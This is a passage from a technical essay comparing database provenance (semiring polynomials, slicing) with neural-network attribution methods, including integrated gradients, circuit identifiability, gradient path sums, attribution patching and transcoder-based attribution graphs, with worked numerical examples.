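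The two networks are equivalent because the expressions inside their outer brackets differ only when x1 is below 1, and both networks then output 0. Both output 1 for x1 = 3 and x2 = 1, and 0 for the baseline x1 = x2 = 0.

The DeepLIFT method works backwards through the network, using the average slope of each step between the baseline and the actual input. In f, the expression inside the outer brackets rises from −1 to 1 while the output rises from 0 to 1, so the average slope is 1/2. x1 therefore contributes 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, and x2 contributes −1 × 1/2 = −0.5. In g, the same expression rises from 0 to 1, so the slope is 1. x1 contributes 2, because the part that depends on it rises from 0 to 2, and x2 contributes −1.

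Both pairs add up to 1, so additive completeness gives no reason to prefer either. Integrated gradients, the method Sundararajan and colleagues propose, uses only the slopes of the whole function and gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), the popular methods SmoothGrad and SHAP also satisfy the axiom.

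### Counting the circuits in one small network

A circuit cannot satisfy implementation invariance, because it names particular neurons, but a single network might still have only one correct circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on networks small enough to search exhaustively. Using a term from statistics, they call explanations identifiable if only one meets the accepted criteria.

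Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, then ran every possible circuit on its own, with all other neurons and connections removed. Of these circuits, 85 got every answer right.

An interpretation of one of these circuits treats every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. It sets a cut-off between activations that count as 0 and those that count as 1, and each gate has to be consistent with the gates that feed it. The circuits had an average of 536 valid interpretations each, 45,543 in total.

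They also worked in the other direction, starting with two possible algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could implement them. To test a match, they patched in activations from another input, made the corresponding change in the algorithm, and compared the outputs. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

The figure of 85 probably overstates the disagreement, because it counts every working circuit, not only the minimal ones. Similarly, the flights table has 14 witnesses for (Paris, Athens), but they come from only two routes. However, Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation. They also question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different account.

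The number of interpretations should be treated with more caution. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another XOR network. Half of them interpret a certain first-layer neuron as "not both inputs are 1", and the other half as "neither input is 1". The neuron's activation is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one is 1, and lowest when both are. The cut-off between 0 and 1 can go in either gap between these three levels, so both interpretations are accurate but incomplete. They conflict because each has to treat the neuron as either 0 or 1.

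Other interpretations in the list differ only in how the output neuron would respond to a combination of hidden values that no input produces. Forcing this combination in an experiment could rule out one of them. The 159 matches are stronger evidence of a real problem because they had already passed tests that intervene on the network.

Larger networks had many more explanations. As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between algorithms and neurons grew from 8 to 3,700. The circuit figures are lower bounds because the search skipped circuits that kept most of the network. They also leave out networks for which the search found no explanation. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match.

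Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. The reduction may occur because a network that computes more gates has less spare capacity for alternatives.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 working circuits. They say the full network has at least as many, provided its earlier layers contain a working circuit. This condition always holds, because the earlier layers as a whole are a working circuit.

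They conclude that current criteria do not guarantee a unique explanation, and that researchers should decide whether they need one. If an explanation only has to help predict or control a network, several can be equally good. If it has to identify the actual mechanism, they suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring it to account for every internal state and justify each component it leaves out. Their networks are tiny, and they accept that large language models may behave differently, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear with size would have to show why.

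### Behaviour or mechanism

If a bank replaces its network with another that makes the same decision for every possible applicant, the reasons for rejecting an applicant should stay the same, because the bank's treatment of applicants has not changed. Implementation invariance is therefore the right requirement here. Minimal sufficient sets, causes, and dependency provenance as defined all meet it, but computed approximations may not.

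An engineer who wants to modify the network needs provenance that follows the steps of the computation, such as lineage or the polynomial. In the flight network, we could replace the neuron h1 with two copies, each with half the original output weight. Every output would stay the same, and so would the minimal sets of flights that guarantee a "yes". But when all flights run, ablating h1 in the original network lowers y from 2 to 1, while ablating one of the copies lowers it only to 1.5. An explanation that ignored the implementation could not predict both effects.

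An explanation of a mechanism therefore has to depend on the implementation, but this does not justify thousands of explanations for the same implementation. A query written in a particular way has exactly one polynomial for each result. The full record of a network's arithmetic is also unique, but it is far too long to read. In a shorter account, the researcher chooses the logic gates. In larger models, the choice of features adds further alternatives.

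One cautious option borrows the idea of the core and reports only the components that appear in every working circuit of the network. Removing any one of them breaks the full network, so each is a cause on its own. But there may be no such components, just as no single flight is essential in the flights example.

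## Recording every derivation: polynomials, paths and gradients

The provenance polynomial lists every derivation of a result, and it can be used to answer several questions without rerunning the query. The closest counterpart in a neural network is the gradient, which is a sum over all the paths from an input to the output. The two formulas look alike, but the gradient supports much weaker claims.

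### One polynomial, several answers

The polynomial of (Paris, Athens), f1·f2 + f3·f4, leaves the meaning of its plus and times signs open, so we can choose meanings that suit the question.

| Question | Plus means | Times means | Values of f1, f2, f3, f4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a route if the airline cancels f1? | Or | And | False, true, true, true | True |
| How many combinations of departures are there in a day? | Addition | Multiplication | 2, 3, 1, 4 departures | 2·3 + 1·4 = 10 |
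| What does the cheapest route cost? | The smaller of the two | Addition | €60, €80, €50, €70 | €120, through Vienna |

In the last row, a cancelled flight has an infinite fare. Without f3, the cheapest route is the one through Rome, at €140.

Each row uses a different semiring. A semiring is a set of values with a "plus", a "times", a 0 and a 1. In the semirings used for provenance, the order and grouping of terms make no difference in either operation. Adding 0 or multiplying by 1 changes nothing, multiplying by 0 gives 0, and a·(b + c) equals a·b + a·c. Subtraction and division need not exist. Green and colleagues prove that these laws hold exactly when certain standard rearrangements of a query leave the annotations unchanged. For example, one rearrangement turns the join of A with the union of B and C into the union of two joins, A with B and A with C.

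They also prove that the polynomial is the most general annotation of this kind. If each variable is given a value in some semiring, evaluating the polynomial always produces the same result as running the query in that semiring from the start. In their example, one result row has the polynomial 2r² + rs. If the source table holds five copies of r and one of s, the polynomial gives 2·25 + 5 = 55, which is the number of copies of the row that the query returns. The polynomial cannot be recovered from the number 55.

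The probabilities of different routes can't simply be added. If each flight runs with probability 0.9, independently of the others, each route is available with probability 0.81. Adding the two gives 1.62, which is not a probability, because the sum double-counts the days when both routes are available. Green and colleagues avoid this by annotating rows with events instead of numbers, so that plus means "either event" and times means "both events". The resulting event, that at least one route is available, has probability 1 − 0.19², or about 96%.

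The result about generality covers only queries without negation. *On the Limitations of Provenance for Queries With Difference* (2011) explains that the polynomials lose their universal property when a query may subtract one table from another. The working provenance system described in *ProvSQL* (2025) therefore uses richer structures than semirings. It also restricts the functions that can summarise a column to those that can combine partial results. This allows sums but excludes averages, because the averages of two groups do not determine the average of all their members.

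### Why a neuron does not fit

A weighted sum is a polynomial, so a network that only computed weighted sums would have a polynomial for each output. Other operations in the network make it difficult to find such a polynomial.

The ReLU function, max(0, x), is not a polynomial, because it is 0 for every negative x, and a polynomial in x with infinitely many zeros is 0 everywhere. A ReLU has to compare its input with zero, but a symbolic annotation has no numerical value until someone assigns values to its variables. Applying a ReLU to two contributions separately and adding the results can also give a different answer from applying it to their sum. For contributions of 3 and −2, max(0, 3 − 2) is 1, but max(0, 3) + max(0, −2) is 3.

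One could instead record which neurons are active on the actual input and treat them as plain sums. When all flights run, both neurons of the flight network are active, and the output is

y = (x1 + x2 − 1) + (x3 + x4 − 1) = 2.

This formula is correct for the actual input, but it fails when we use it as we would use a provenance polynomial. If the airline cancels f1 and f2, the formula gives y = 0, which means "no". The network gives y = 1, because h1 stops at 0 instead of falling to −1. The database polynomial correctly gives 0·0 + 1·1 = 1.

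A semiring can use the maximum as its "plus" and ordinary addition as its "times". A ReLU fits into this semiring, but negative weights do not, because multiplying two numbers by −1 reverses their order.

A softmax, which attention heads use to divide their attention among tokens, gives token i the weight

exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ),

where sᵢ is the token's score. A semiring has no division, and every weight depends on every score. Two tokens with equal scores get half the attention each, and adding a third with the same score reduces both to a third. In a database, a new row can add products to a polynomial but leaves the existing ones as they were.

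### A provenance graph of the forward pass

A less ambitious approach is to record the computation without turning it into a polynomial. Zhang, Zhou and Ujcich (2024), in *Provenance-Enabled Explainable AI*, store a model's run as a graph. Some nodes hold values, such as inputs, weights and intermediate results, and others hold operations, such as sums and products.

Their system, PXAI, uses this graph to speed up existing explanation methods. The main method changes one input feature at a time, runs the model again and measures the effect on the output. PXAI first traces backwards from the output to everything it depends on, then forwards from the changed feature to everything it affects. Only values in both traces need recalculating, and PXAI can reuse the others.

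| Model | Task | Added time for recording | Speed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic graphical model | Explaining the topics of documents | Grows in proportion to the number of inputs | About 100,000 times |
| Multilayer perceptron | Explaining credit scores | More than 40% | None with the full graph, at most 4 times after pruning |
| k-means clustering | Updating clusters after deleting an image | Less than 15% | More than 5 times, and up to 35 times |

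The large gain for the graphical model, which links many variables through probabilities, comes from its sparse connections. A single feature affects only a small part of the graph. In the perceptron, each neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer, so both traces include nearly everything, as lineage does for training data.

The graph can still help to find errors in a model whose parts have readable labels, which the individual numbers in a perceptron lack. In another test, a graphical model identified a church in a photograph as a barn. An influence query on the graph pointed to two word-similarity scores, 0.301 between "barn" and "cross" but only 0.097 between "church" and "cross".

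To shrink dense graphs, PXAI removes the connections with the lowest importance:

importance of e = α·|contribution of e| + β·|derivative along e|.

The contribution is the change in the output when the connection is removed, and the user chooses the weights α and β. PXAI removes connections in batches, recalculating the scores each time, and stops when the output or its derivatives would differ too much from the original.

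For one person with a poor credit score, Zhang and colleagues pruned half the connections, and the explanation kept five of the six most influential features, with the top three unchanged. This is encouraging, but it is only one case. The tolerance they used also applies only at the person's actual data, whereas the explanation method works by changing those data. The importance score has the same weakness as single ablation, because a dormant backup scores zero while the primary components work, so pruning would discard it first.

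To use PXAI, developers have to add recording commands to their code. PXAI also keeps the whole graph in memory and does not use graphics processors, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge as obstacles to applying it to large language models. *DeepProv* (2025) records similar graphs for neural networks, modelled on the audit logs that operating systems keep for security.

### A gradient is a sum over paths

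A derivative gives each connection in such a graph a number: how fast the value at its end changes as the value at its start changes, with that step's other inputs fixed. The gradient of the output y with respect to an earlier value u combines these numbers:

dy/du = Σ over all paths from u to y of (the product of the derivatives along the path).

If each connection had its own variable, the formula for the gradient would be a polynomial, with products for connections used in sequence and a sum over alternative paths. *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2023) uses the formula's semiring structure to compute quantities other than the gradient. The parallel with provenance polynomials comes from comparing the two formulas.

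The parallel is limited even before any numbers are considered, because path sums do not distinguish inputs that work together from inputs that can replace one another. A product in a provenance polynomial contains the tuples that a derivation needs together, but a path from one input includes no other inputs. In the flight network, h1 reaches 1 only if x1 and x2 are both 1, yet these inputs lie on separate paths through h1. The inputs x1 and x3 also lie on separate paths, although they belong to alternative routes.

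Listing the paths is usually impossible. A network with ten layers of 1,000 neurons has about 10³⁰ paths from an input to the output, but only about nine million connections between those layers. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, avoids listing the paths by working backwards from the output and reusing partial results. This works because multiplication distributes over addition, which is true in every semiring, so the same algorithm can be used in any of them. An earlier method that listed the paths had to handle 40,000 for a language model with just two layers.

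Du and colleagues use two alternatives to the ordinary sum. In the first, they replace it with a maximum, which gives the value of the path with the largest product. In the second, they measure how widely the gradient spreads over the paths. If g(p) is the product along the path p, the share of that path is

s(p) = |g(p)| / (the sum of |g| over all paths),

and the entropy is −Σ s(p)·log s(p). It is 0 if one path carries everything and highest if all paths have equal shares.

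The maximum version, as Du and colleagues define it, has a flaw because multiplication does not distribute over a maximum when some derivatives are negative. Suppose a connection with derivative −1 leads from u to v, and two connections with derivatives 2 and 3 lead from v to y. The path products are −2 and −3, so the maximum is −2, but the algorithm first takes the maximum of 2 and 3 and then multiplies by −1, which gives −3. They also mention a variant that uses absolute values, which solves this problem but discards the signs.

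### What the paths showed in practice

An attention head compares a "query" from one token with a "key" from each token to compute how much weight each token gets, then combines the tokens' "values" using those weights. A skip connection carries each token's numbers past the attention step unchanged. Du and colleagues asked whether the strongest path goes through the query, the key, the value or the skip connection.

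They first trained a one-layer model to decide whether the first number in a list of ten appears again. The strongest paths were consistent with the expected method, which is to compare the query of the first number with the keys of the others. The largest values passed through the key of the repeated number.

They then studied BERT, an older language model, on 670 sentences in which it had to choose between a singular and a plural verb. After "all the other albums produced by this band", for example, the verb must agree with "albums", not "band". For the subject of the sentence, the strongest path mostly followed the skip connections until the last layer, where it went through the attention step, with 76% of the gradient passing through the keys. The pattern was similar for misleading nouns like "band", but the values were smaller.

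These results are what one would expect of attention, but Du and colleagues did not ablate the keys to test whether BERT's choice of verb depended on them. A third experiment contradicted their prediction that harder tasks would spread the gradient over more paths. Among tasks with two possible answers, the entropy seemed to fall as difficulty rose.

Computing all three quantities for one sentence could take several minutes with their software, even on this six-layer version of BERT. The number of steps grows only in proportion to the number of connections, but standard machine learning software does not support other semirings.

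*The Gradient of Algebraic Model Counting* (Maene and De Raedt, 2025) extends backpropagation in semirings to logical formulas. It defines the gradient with respect to a fact as the formula's value when that fact is true. For "(x or y) and z", the gradient with respect to x in the counting semiring is 2, because z must be true but y can be either true or false. This definition works even for true-or-false values, which have no ordinary derivatives. The gradient with respect to a variable is the difference between the formula's values when the fact is true and when it is false, so it exists only in semirings with subtraction.

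### Two active paths and a gradient of zero

The sum over paths can be zero even if every path is active. Take two neurons and an output:

a = max(0, 2u), b = max(0, 2u − 1) and y = a − b.

When u is 1, a is 2, b is 1 and y is 1. The path through a has the derivative product 2·1 = +2, and the path through b has 2·(−1) = −2, so they sum to a gradient of 0. But ablating a changes y from 1 to −1, and ablating b changes it to 2, so both neurons matter. The input also matters, because setting u to 0 changes y to 0. The gradient is zero only because y stays at 1 for every u of at least 0.5.

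The other quantities are still nonzero. The maximum is 2. The entropy uses absolute values, so it is log 2, the highest possible for two paths. But the entropy alone does not show that the paths have opposite signs, since it would be the same for +2 and +2.

A database derivation cannot disappear in this way, because the coefficients of a provenance polynomial are natural numbers and adding one derivation never removes another. The two paths through a and b would also remain separate terms if we kept a variable for each connection. They cancel only when we replace the variables with numbers that can be negative. The laws of a semiring allow such numbers. *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (2011) notes that structures with subtraction can be semirings too. To keep every path, we would therefore have to store the polynomial before evaluating it, and for a large network it would have far too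 many terms.

Cancellation also affects searches for important components in language models. *AtP* (2024) examines attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each component. The method misses some important components because their direct effect on the output and their effects through later components cancel in the gradient. In two of the worst misses that the paper corrects, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect. The correction sets the gradient to zero at one later layer, which interrupts some indirect paths and prevents exact cancellation. The method also misses components when attention is saturated, because the softmax then barely responds to small changes but can respond strongly to a large one.

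*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) finds that most of the error in attribution patching's estimates comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, rather than from curvature at the patched component. A correction based on second derivatives improves them in models with up to nine billion parameters. According to the paper, better estimates for single components do not establish that a circuit is complete or minimal.

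### Slices in the role of tangents

*Galois Slicing as Automatic Differentiation* (Atkey and Perera, 2025) compares provenance with derivatives in another way. Program slicing identifies the parts of a program and its input that were responsible for a chosen part of the output. In Galois slicing, each value has a set of approximations, which are copies of it with some parts blanked out.

The example is a list of three labelled numbers, `a: 0`, `b: 1` and `a: 1`, and a query that adds up the numbers with a given label. For label `a`, the result is 0 + 1 = 1, and tracing backwards gives the first and third numbers as the slice. For label `b`, the result is also 1, but the slice contains only the second number. Running forwards instead shows whether the query can still compute a result when part of the input is missing. If we blank out the third number, the query can no longer compute the total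 for `a`.

A partly blanked input is enough to compute a chosen part of the output if and only if it contains the slice for that part. This relation between the two directions is called a Galois connection. Automatic differentiation, which includes backpropagation, also runs in two directions, and Atkey and Perera match it to slicing point by point.

| | Galois slicing | Automatic differentiation |
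|---|---|---|
| Attached to each value | Its approximations | Its tangents, which describe small changes |
| Forwards | From a partly blanked input to what remains of the output, preserving what two approximations have in common | From a small change in the input to the resulting change in the output, preserving sums |
| Backwards | From part of the output to the least input it needs, preserving the combination of two parts | From the output back to the input, preserving sums |
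| Link between the directions | A Galois connection | Each is the transpose of the other |

Both methods also obey a chain rule, so a program can process each step separately and combine the results. Atkey and Perera use this to build a slicing method for a small programming language. They present the correspondence as an analogy and conjecture a formal version.

Galois slicing needs a single least slice, which does not always exist. Parallel-OR, for example, returns true as soon as either input is known to be true, even if the other is unknown. When both inputs are true, either one alone is enough to make the output true. These two slices have nothing in common, and a blank input is not enough, so there is no least slice, as with the formula "P or Q". Galois slicing therefore excludes parallel-OR.

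An ordinary program avoids the problem by checking the inputs in a fixed order or by always reading both. The slice then contains one input or both, depending on the implementation, whereas dependency provenance is defined independently of the implementation. A neuron that computes "or" adds both inputs before applying its threshold. Slicing that arithmetic step by step would therefore include every input with a nonzero weight, even though one of them may be enough.

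Blanking out a number is a crude approximation, so Atkey and Perera also let a number vary within an interval around its actual value. Suppose the total for label a only has to stay between 0.9 and 1.1. Tracing backwards then gives a range of −0.1 to 0.1 for the first number and 0.9 to 1.1 for the third, while the number labelled b can take any value.

These intervals resemble a minimal set with stated ranges, but they do not guarantee the result if both numbers change. When both are at their upper ends, the total is 0.1 + 1.1 = 1.2. Atkey and Perera state that each interval assumes the other number stays the same, and they compare this with partial derivatives. Their forward rule makes the same assumption and gives a range of 0.9 to 1.1 for the total, although the total could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2.

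To guarantee the total, the two numbers would have to share the tolerance of 0.1. They could have 0.05 each, or 0.02 and 0.08, and neither division is better than the other. The intervals are unique because each is calculated with only one number changing. For the same reason, keeping both numbers within their intervals does not guarantee the total when both change.

Atkey and Perera suggest, as future work, extending the approach to heat maps, which use gradients to highlight the parts of an image that contributed to a classification. An approximation could then be a copy of the image with some pixels partly blurred.

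### What a gradient can claim

A gradient is the best straight-line approximation of a function near one input. It therefore predicts the effect of a small enough change.

Even with a provenance polynomial, the gradient can mispredict the effect of a deletion. In f1·f2 + f3·f4, with every flight running, the derivative with respect to f1 is f2 = 1, and cancelling f1 removes exactly one route. But in the earlier example, where 2r² + rs gives 55 copies of the result, the derivative with respect to r is 4r + s = 21. At that rate, deleting all five copies of r would remove 5·21 = 105 copies of the result, almost twice as many as there are. This linear estimate is wrong because r occurs twice in one of the products.

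A gradient can be computed in its own semiring. *Semirings for Probabilistic and Neuro-Symbolic Logic Programming* (2024) annotates each fact with a pair, a value and its derivative, and applies the ordinary rules for differentiating sums and products. A derivative can thus be a legitimate annotation in the database sense, but that does not make it a witness, because it is a rate of change and no threshold on it separates the data that suffice for the output from the rest.

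The gradient alone does not determine the minimal sufficient sets, even when the linear approximation is exact. For the three-input unit that outputs "yes" if 3x1 + 2x2 + 2x3 ≥ 5, the gradient of the sum is (3, 2, 2) at every input. Yet the minimal sufficient sets at the input (1, 1, 1) changed when the free inputs ranged from 0.5 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1. The gradient is the same in both cases because it contains neither the range nor the margin by which the sum exceeds 5.

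A gradient can help prove sufficiency if it is bounded throughout the range, not just known at one point. If the derivative with respect to an input never exceeds L in size, moving that input by d changes the output by at most L·d. Inputs can then be left free as long as their combined effect on the output stays within the margin. In the example with two cancelling paths, the derivative is 0 at u = 1 but reaches 2 for smaller values of u. The bound for moving u from 1 to 0 is therefore 2, which covers the actual drop of 1.

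## Attribution graphs and the part they leave unexplained

A language model has too many paths from input to output for anyone to read. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) reduce that number by rebuilding part of the model from simpler pieces. On a single prompt, most of the rebuilt computation is addition, so they can draw it as an attribution graph, whose edges show how much each piece contributes to the next. The rebuilt part never matches the original exactly, so the graph includes the mismatch as separate nodes, which researchers can use to calculate how much of the output remains unexplained.

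### From neurons to features

The first step replaces the model's blocks of neurons. Ameisen and colleagues train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of those blocks using features that people can interpret more easily. At each layer and token position, the transcoder reads the same numbers as the block and computes an activation for every feature. A feature stays at 0 unless its input exceeds a learned threshold. An active feature adds a fixed pattern of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the block outputs at its own layer and all later ones. The reconstructed output of the block at layer l is

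Σ W(k→l)·a(k), summed over all layers k up to l.

Here a(k) lists the feature activations at layer k, and W(k→l) holds the patterns those features write to layer l. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and true outputs and penalises active features, so that only a few are active at once.

Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. The largest for the research model had 10 million features, an average of 88 active features per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Haiku, the figures were 30 million features, 235 active per token, and 21.7% error.

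Replacing the model's neurons with these features gives a "replacement model". Small errors build up from layer to layer, so its predictions often differ from the original model's. On prompts where the research model predicted the right next token with less than 80% confidence, the replacement model predicted the same token about half the time.

### A graph for one prompt

To explain a particular output, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model, which works for one prompt only. They add back the reconstruction error at each layer and token position as a constant. If a block wrote the number 5 and the features produce only 4.2, an error term supplies the missing 0.8. They also freeze the attention patterns, so each head gives every token the same weight as in the original run, whatever happens to the features. (They do the same with the factors that rescale the numbers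 between layers.)

The error terms make the output match the original exactly, however poor the features are, so the match is no evidence that the features explain anything. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match also holds only for the given input, because the error terms are specific to that input.

The graph has four kinds of nodes: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. The edge from a feature s to a later node t has the weight

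A(s→t) = a(s)·w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activation of s, and w(s→t) is the strength of all the fixed connections from s to t that don't pass through another feature. The edges into a feature add up to the number that the feature compares with its threshold. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing back from the output stops when it reaches them.

In one example, the prompt gives the name of an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, followed by an opening bracket and the letter N. The model completes the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features that promote the matching letter, and these lead to "DAG".

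The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it by influence. They take the absolute value of every edge weight and rescale the weights of the edges entering each node to sum to 1, so that each edge represents a share of its target's input. To find a node's influence on the output, they multiply the shares along each path between them and add the products. By default, they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically removes nine nodes in ten.

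A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, and researchers group those with similar roles by hand. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates this step by clustering nodes that respond to the same tokens and have similar effects on the output.

### Checking the graph against the model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, which may work differently from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues therefore change the features in the original and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

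For the sum 36 + 59, Haiku's graph has one path for the approximate size of the result and another for its last digit. Suppressing the "ends in 6" feature changed the answer from 95 to 98, which is still about the right size but has the last digit we would expect if both numbers ended in 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the "ends in 9" feature should give 92, as if both numbers ended in 6, but it gave 91.

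Across 20 prompts, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes in both models. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Over more layers, the two models diverged, especially in the size of the changes.

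These checks are weaker than they may appear. With attention frozen, an intervention on one feature is almost certain to have the predicted direct effect on the next, because the prediction and the intervention use the same fixed weights. Only the later, indirect effects really test the graph. Ameisen and colleagues also report that setting a feature to zero is often not enough to change the output, so they set it to a negative multiple of its original value. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of the mechanisms.

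### Two scores for the remainder

Ameisen and colleagues score a graph by how much of the influence comes from error nodes. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, describe the two scores as follows:

- The replacement score is the share of paths, weighted by influence, that run from the prompt's tokens to the output entirely through features.
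- The completeness score is the share of each node's direct input that comes from features or tokens, averaged over the nodes and weighted by their influence on the output.

Both scores measure influence completeness. In a small example, an output gets 60% of its input from feature a, 30% from feature b and 10% from an error node. Feature a gets half of its input from tokens and half from errors. For feature b, the split is 80% and 20%. The replacement score is

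0.6·0.5 + 0.3·0.8 = 0.54.

The completeness score is the average of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, weighted by 1, 0.6 and 0.3, or about 0.76. The replacement score is lower because it excludes any path that contains an error node, whereas the completeness score counts the parts that features explain.

Pruned nodes count as errors, so the scores also show what a shorter explanation costs. Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for another acronym:

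| Share of influence kept in pruning | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Nothing in the database definitions corresponds to this table. Deleting a term from a provenance polynomial removes one derivation from the explanation, but the remaining terms still describe the others exactly. The only complete version of an attribution graph contains error nodes, which represent the part of the computation that the graph leaves unexplained. Its completeness is therefore measured as a fraction.

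### Reported scores

The published values come from different models and prompts, so they cannot be ranked against each other. Ameisen and colleagues compared their cross-layer features with features trained separately for each layer, using a sentence about phoning a patent examiner. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) gives approximate figures for two small open models.

| Graph | Completeness | Replacement |
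|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, cross-layer features, one prompt | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Ameisen and colleagues, separate features for each layer, same prompt | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Draye and colleagues, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, cross-layer features | About 0.95 | About 0.8 |

The first two graphs have nearly equal completeness scores but very different replacement scores. Separate features produce longer chains, and each extra step makes a chain more likely to include an error node. In another example, chains of separate features average 3.7 steps from token to output, compared with 2.3 for cross-layer features.

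Transcoders can score high on completeness and still reconstruct the blocks' outputs poorly. Those of Draye and colleagues have a completeness of about 0.95 but leave 20% to 30% of the variance in the outputs unexplained. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a larger model, Qwen3-8B, and let the transcoder divide a fixed total of 360 active features per token among the model's 36 layers. This raised the completeness and replacement scores, but about 27% of the variance remained unexplained. When every layer had an equal share of the features, the unexplained variance was above 40% in layers 15 to 19, and the flexible division lowered it there by less than two percentage points.

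Better reconstruction does not always mean better scores. Der and colleagues built graphs for 300 conversations with three kinds of features, and the features with the best scores were slightly worse at reconstructing individual tokens than the runners-up. Scores also rose with the length of the conversation, for reasons the researchers leave open. With the same features, a threshold such as "at least 0.8" may therefore be easier to meet on a long conversation than on a short one.

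Graphs can also use the model's own neurons, which need no reconstruction. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, keep only the most active neurons at each layer and treat the rest as error. With 10 to 100 active units per token, the neuron graphs had lower replacement scores than graphs built from one family of transcoders, Gemma Scope, but not lower than graphs built from another. Keeping every neuron gives a score of 1.0, just as the whole table is always a witness. A high score therefore means little unless the graph is also small.

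*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests neuron circuits by ablation instead of counting error nodes. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B to choose between singular and plural verbs, and replaced the activation of every neuron outside the circuit with its average. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and removing them destroyed nearly all of it. Arora and colleagues call the result of the removal "completeness", and a perfect circuit scores 0 because none of the behaviour should remain. This is the removal test from the work on GPT-2 small, and it differs from influence completeness, for which the best score is 1.

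### What error nodes and frozen attention hide

An error node shows that something is missing, but not what. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for malware in which the capital letters are scrambled. Haiku refuses, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so nobody can trace the refusal back to the request. The transcoder's training data probably contained little text of this kind. Graphs may therefore be least informative for unusual inputs, which are often the ones that need explaining.

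Frozen attention leaves a gap that the scores do not measure. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with the word "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph correctly traces this to the earlier "Sally". The model attended to that word because it also followed "Aunt", but the graph does not show this because the match took place in the attention patterns, which the graph treats as fixed. In database terms, the graph gives the where-provenance of the word but omits the join condition that selected it.

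Ameisen and colleagues found the same problem with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph shows that the answer "B" came from the option labelled B, but not how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. No error node marks the omission, so a graph could have a completeness score of 1 and still leave out the step a reader most wants to understand.

Tracing attention as well would mean attributing each attention weight to pairs of features, one at each token, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reduces the work by retraining GPT-2 to use fewer attention connections. The retrained model needed one-sixteenth as many pairs of token positions as the original to account for 90% of the attribution. But retraining changes the model, so the simpler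 explanation may not apply to the original.

A third gap comes from inactive features. Haiku has "can't answer" features that promote a refusal, and features for well-known names suppress them. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" features are off, but the standard graph shows only active features. The same problem led Bogaerts and colleagues to include negative facts in database explanations. A database can list its absent rows, but a transcoder has millions of inactive features, and very few of them matter. Ameisen and colleagues find candidates for the ones that matter by comparing prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about an invented person named Michael Batkin.

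Even a transcoder with no reconstruction error could compute the right outputs by a different mechanism from the model's. For the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", features trained separately for each layer form a chain of seven steps in which "Copenhagen" features activate one another. Cross-layer features reduce the chain to a single layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the model passes the information along in several steps, the graph is wrong about the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues accept that they cannot guarantee that the transcoder's mechanism matches the model's and have to test for this afterwards.

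### Why sums resist minimal explanations

Better methods might correct missing features and frozen attention. Another difficulty would remain even in a perfect graph, because much of a network's computation consists of adding many contributions.

Suppose an output of 10 is the sum of twelve contributions: 4, 3 and ten of 0.3 each. Removing a contribution sets it to 0. If the result only has to stay at 6 or above, the smallest sufficient set is 4 and 3, which add up to 7. These two terms make a short and natural explanation, but other sufficient sets are also subset-minimal. The 4 and any seven of the small contributions add up to 6.1, and the 3 and all ten small ones add up to exactly 6.

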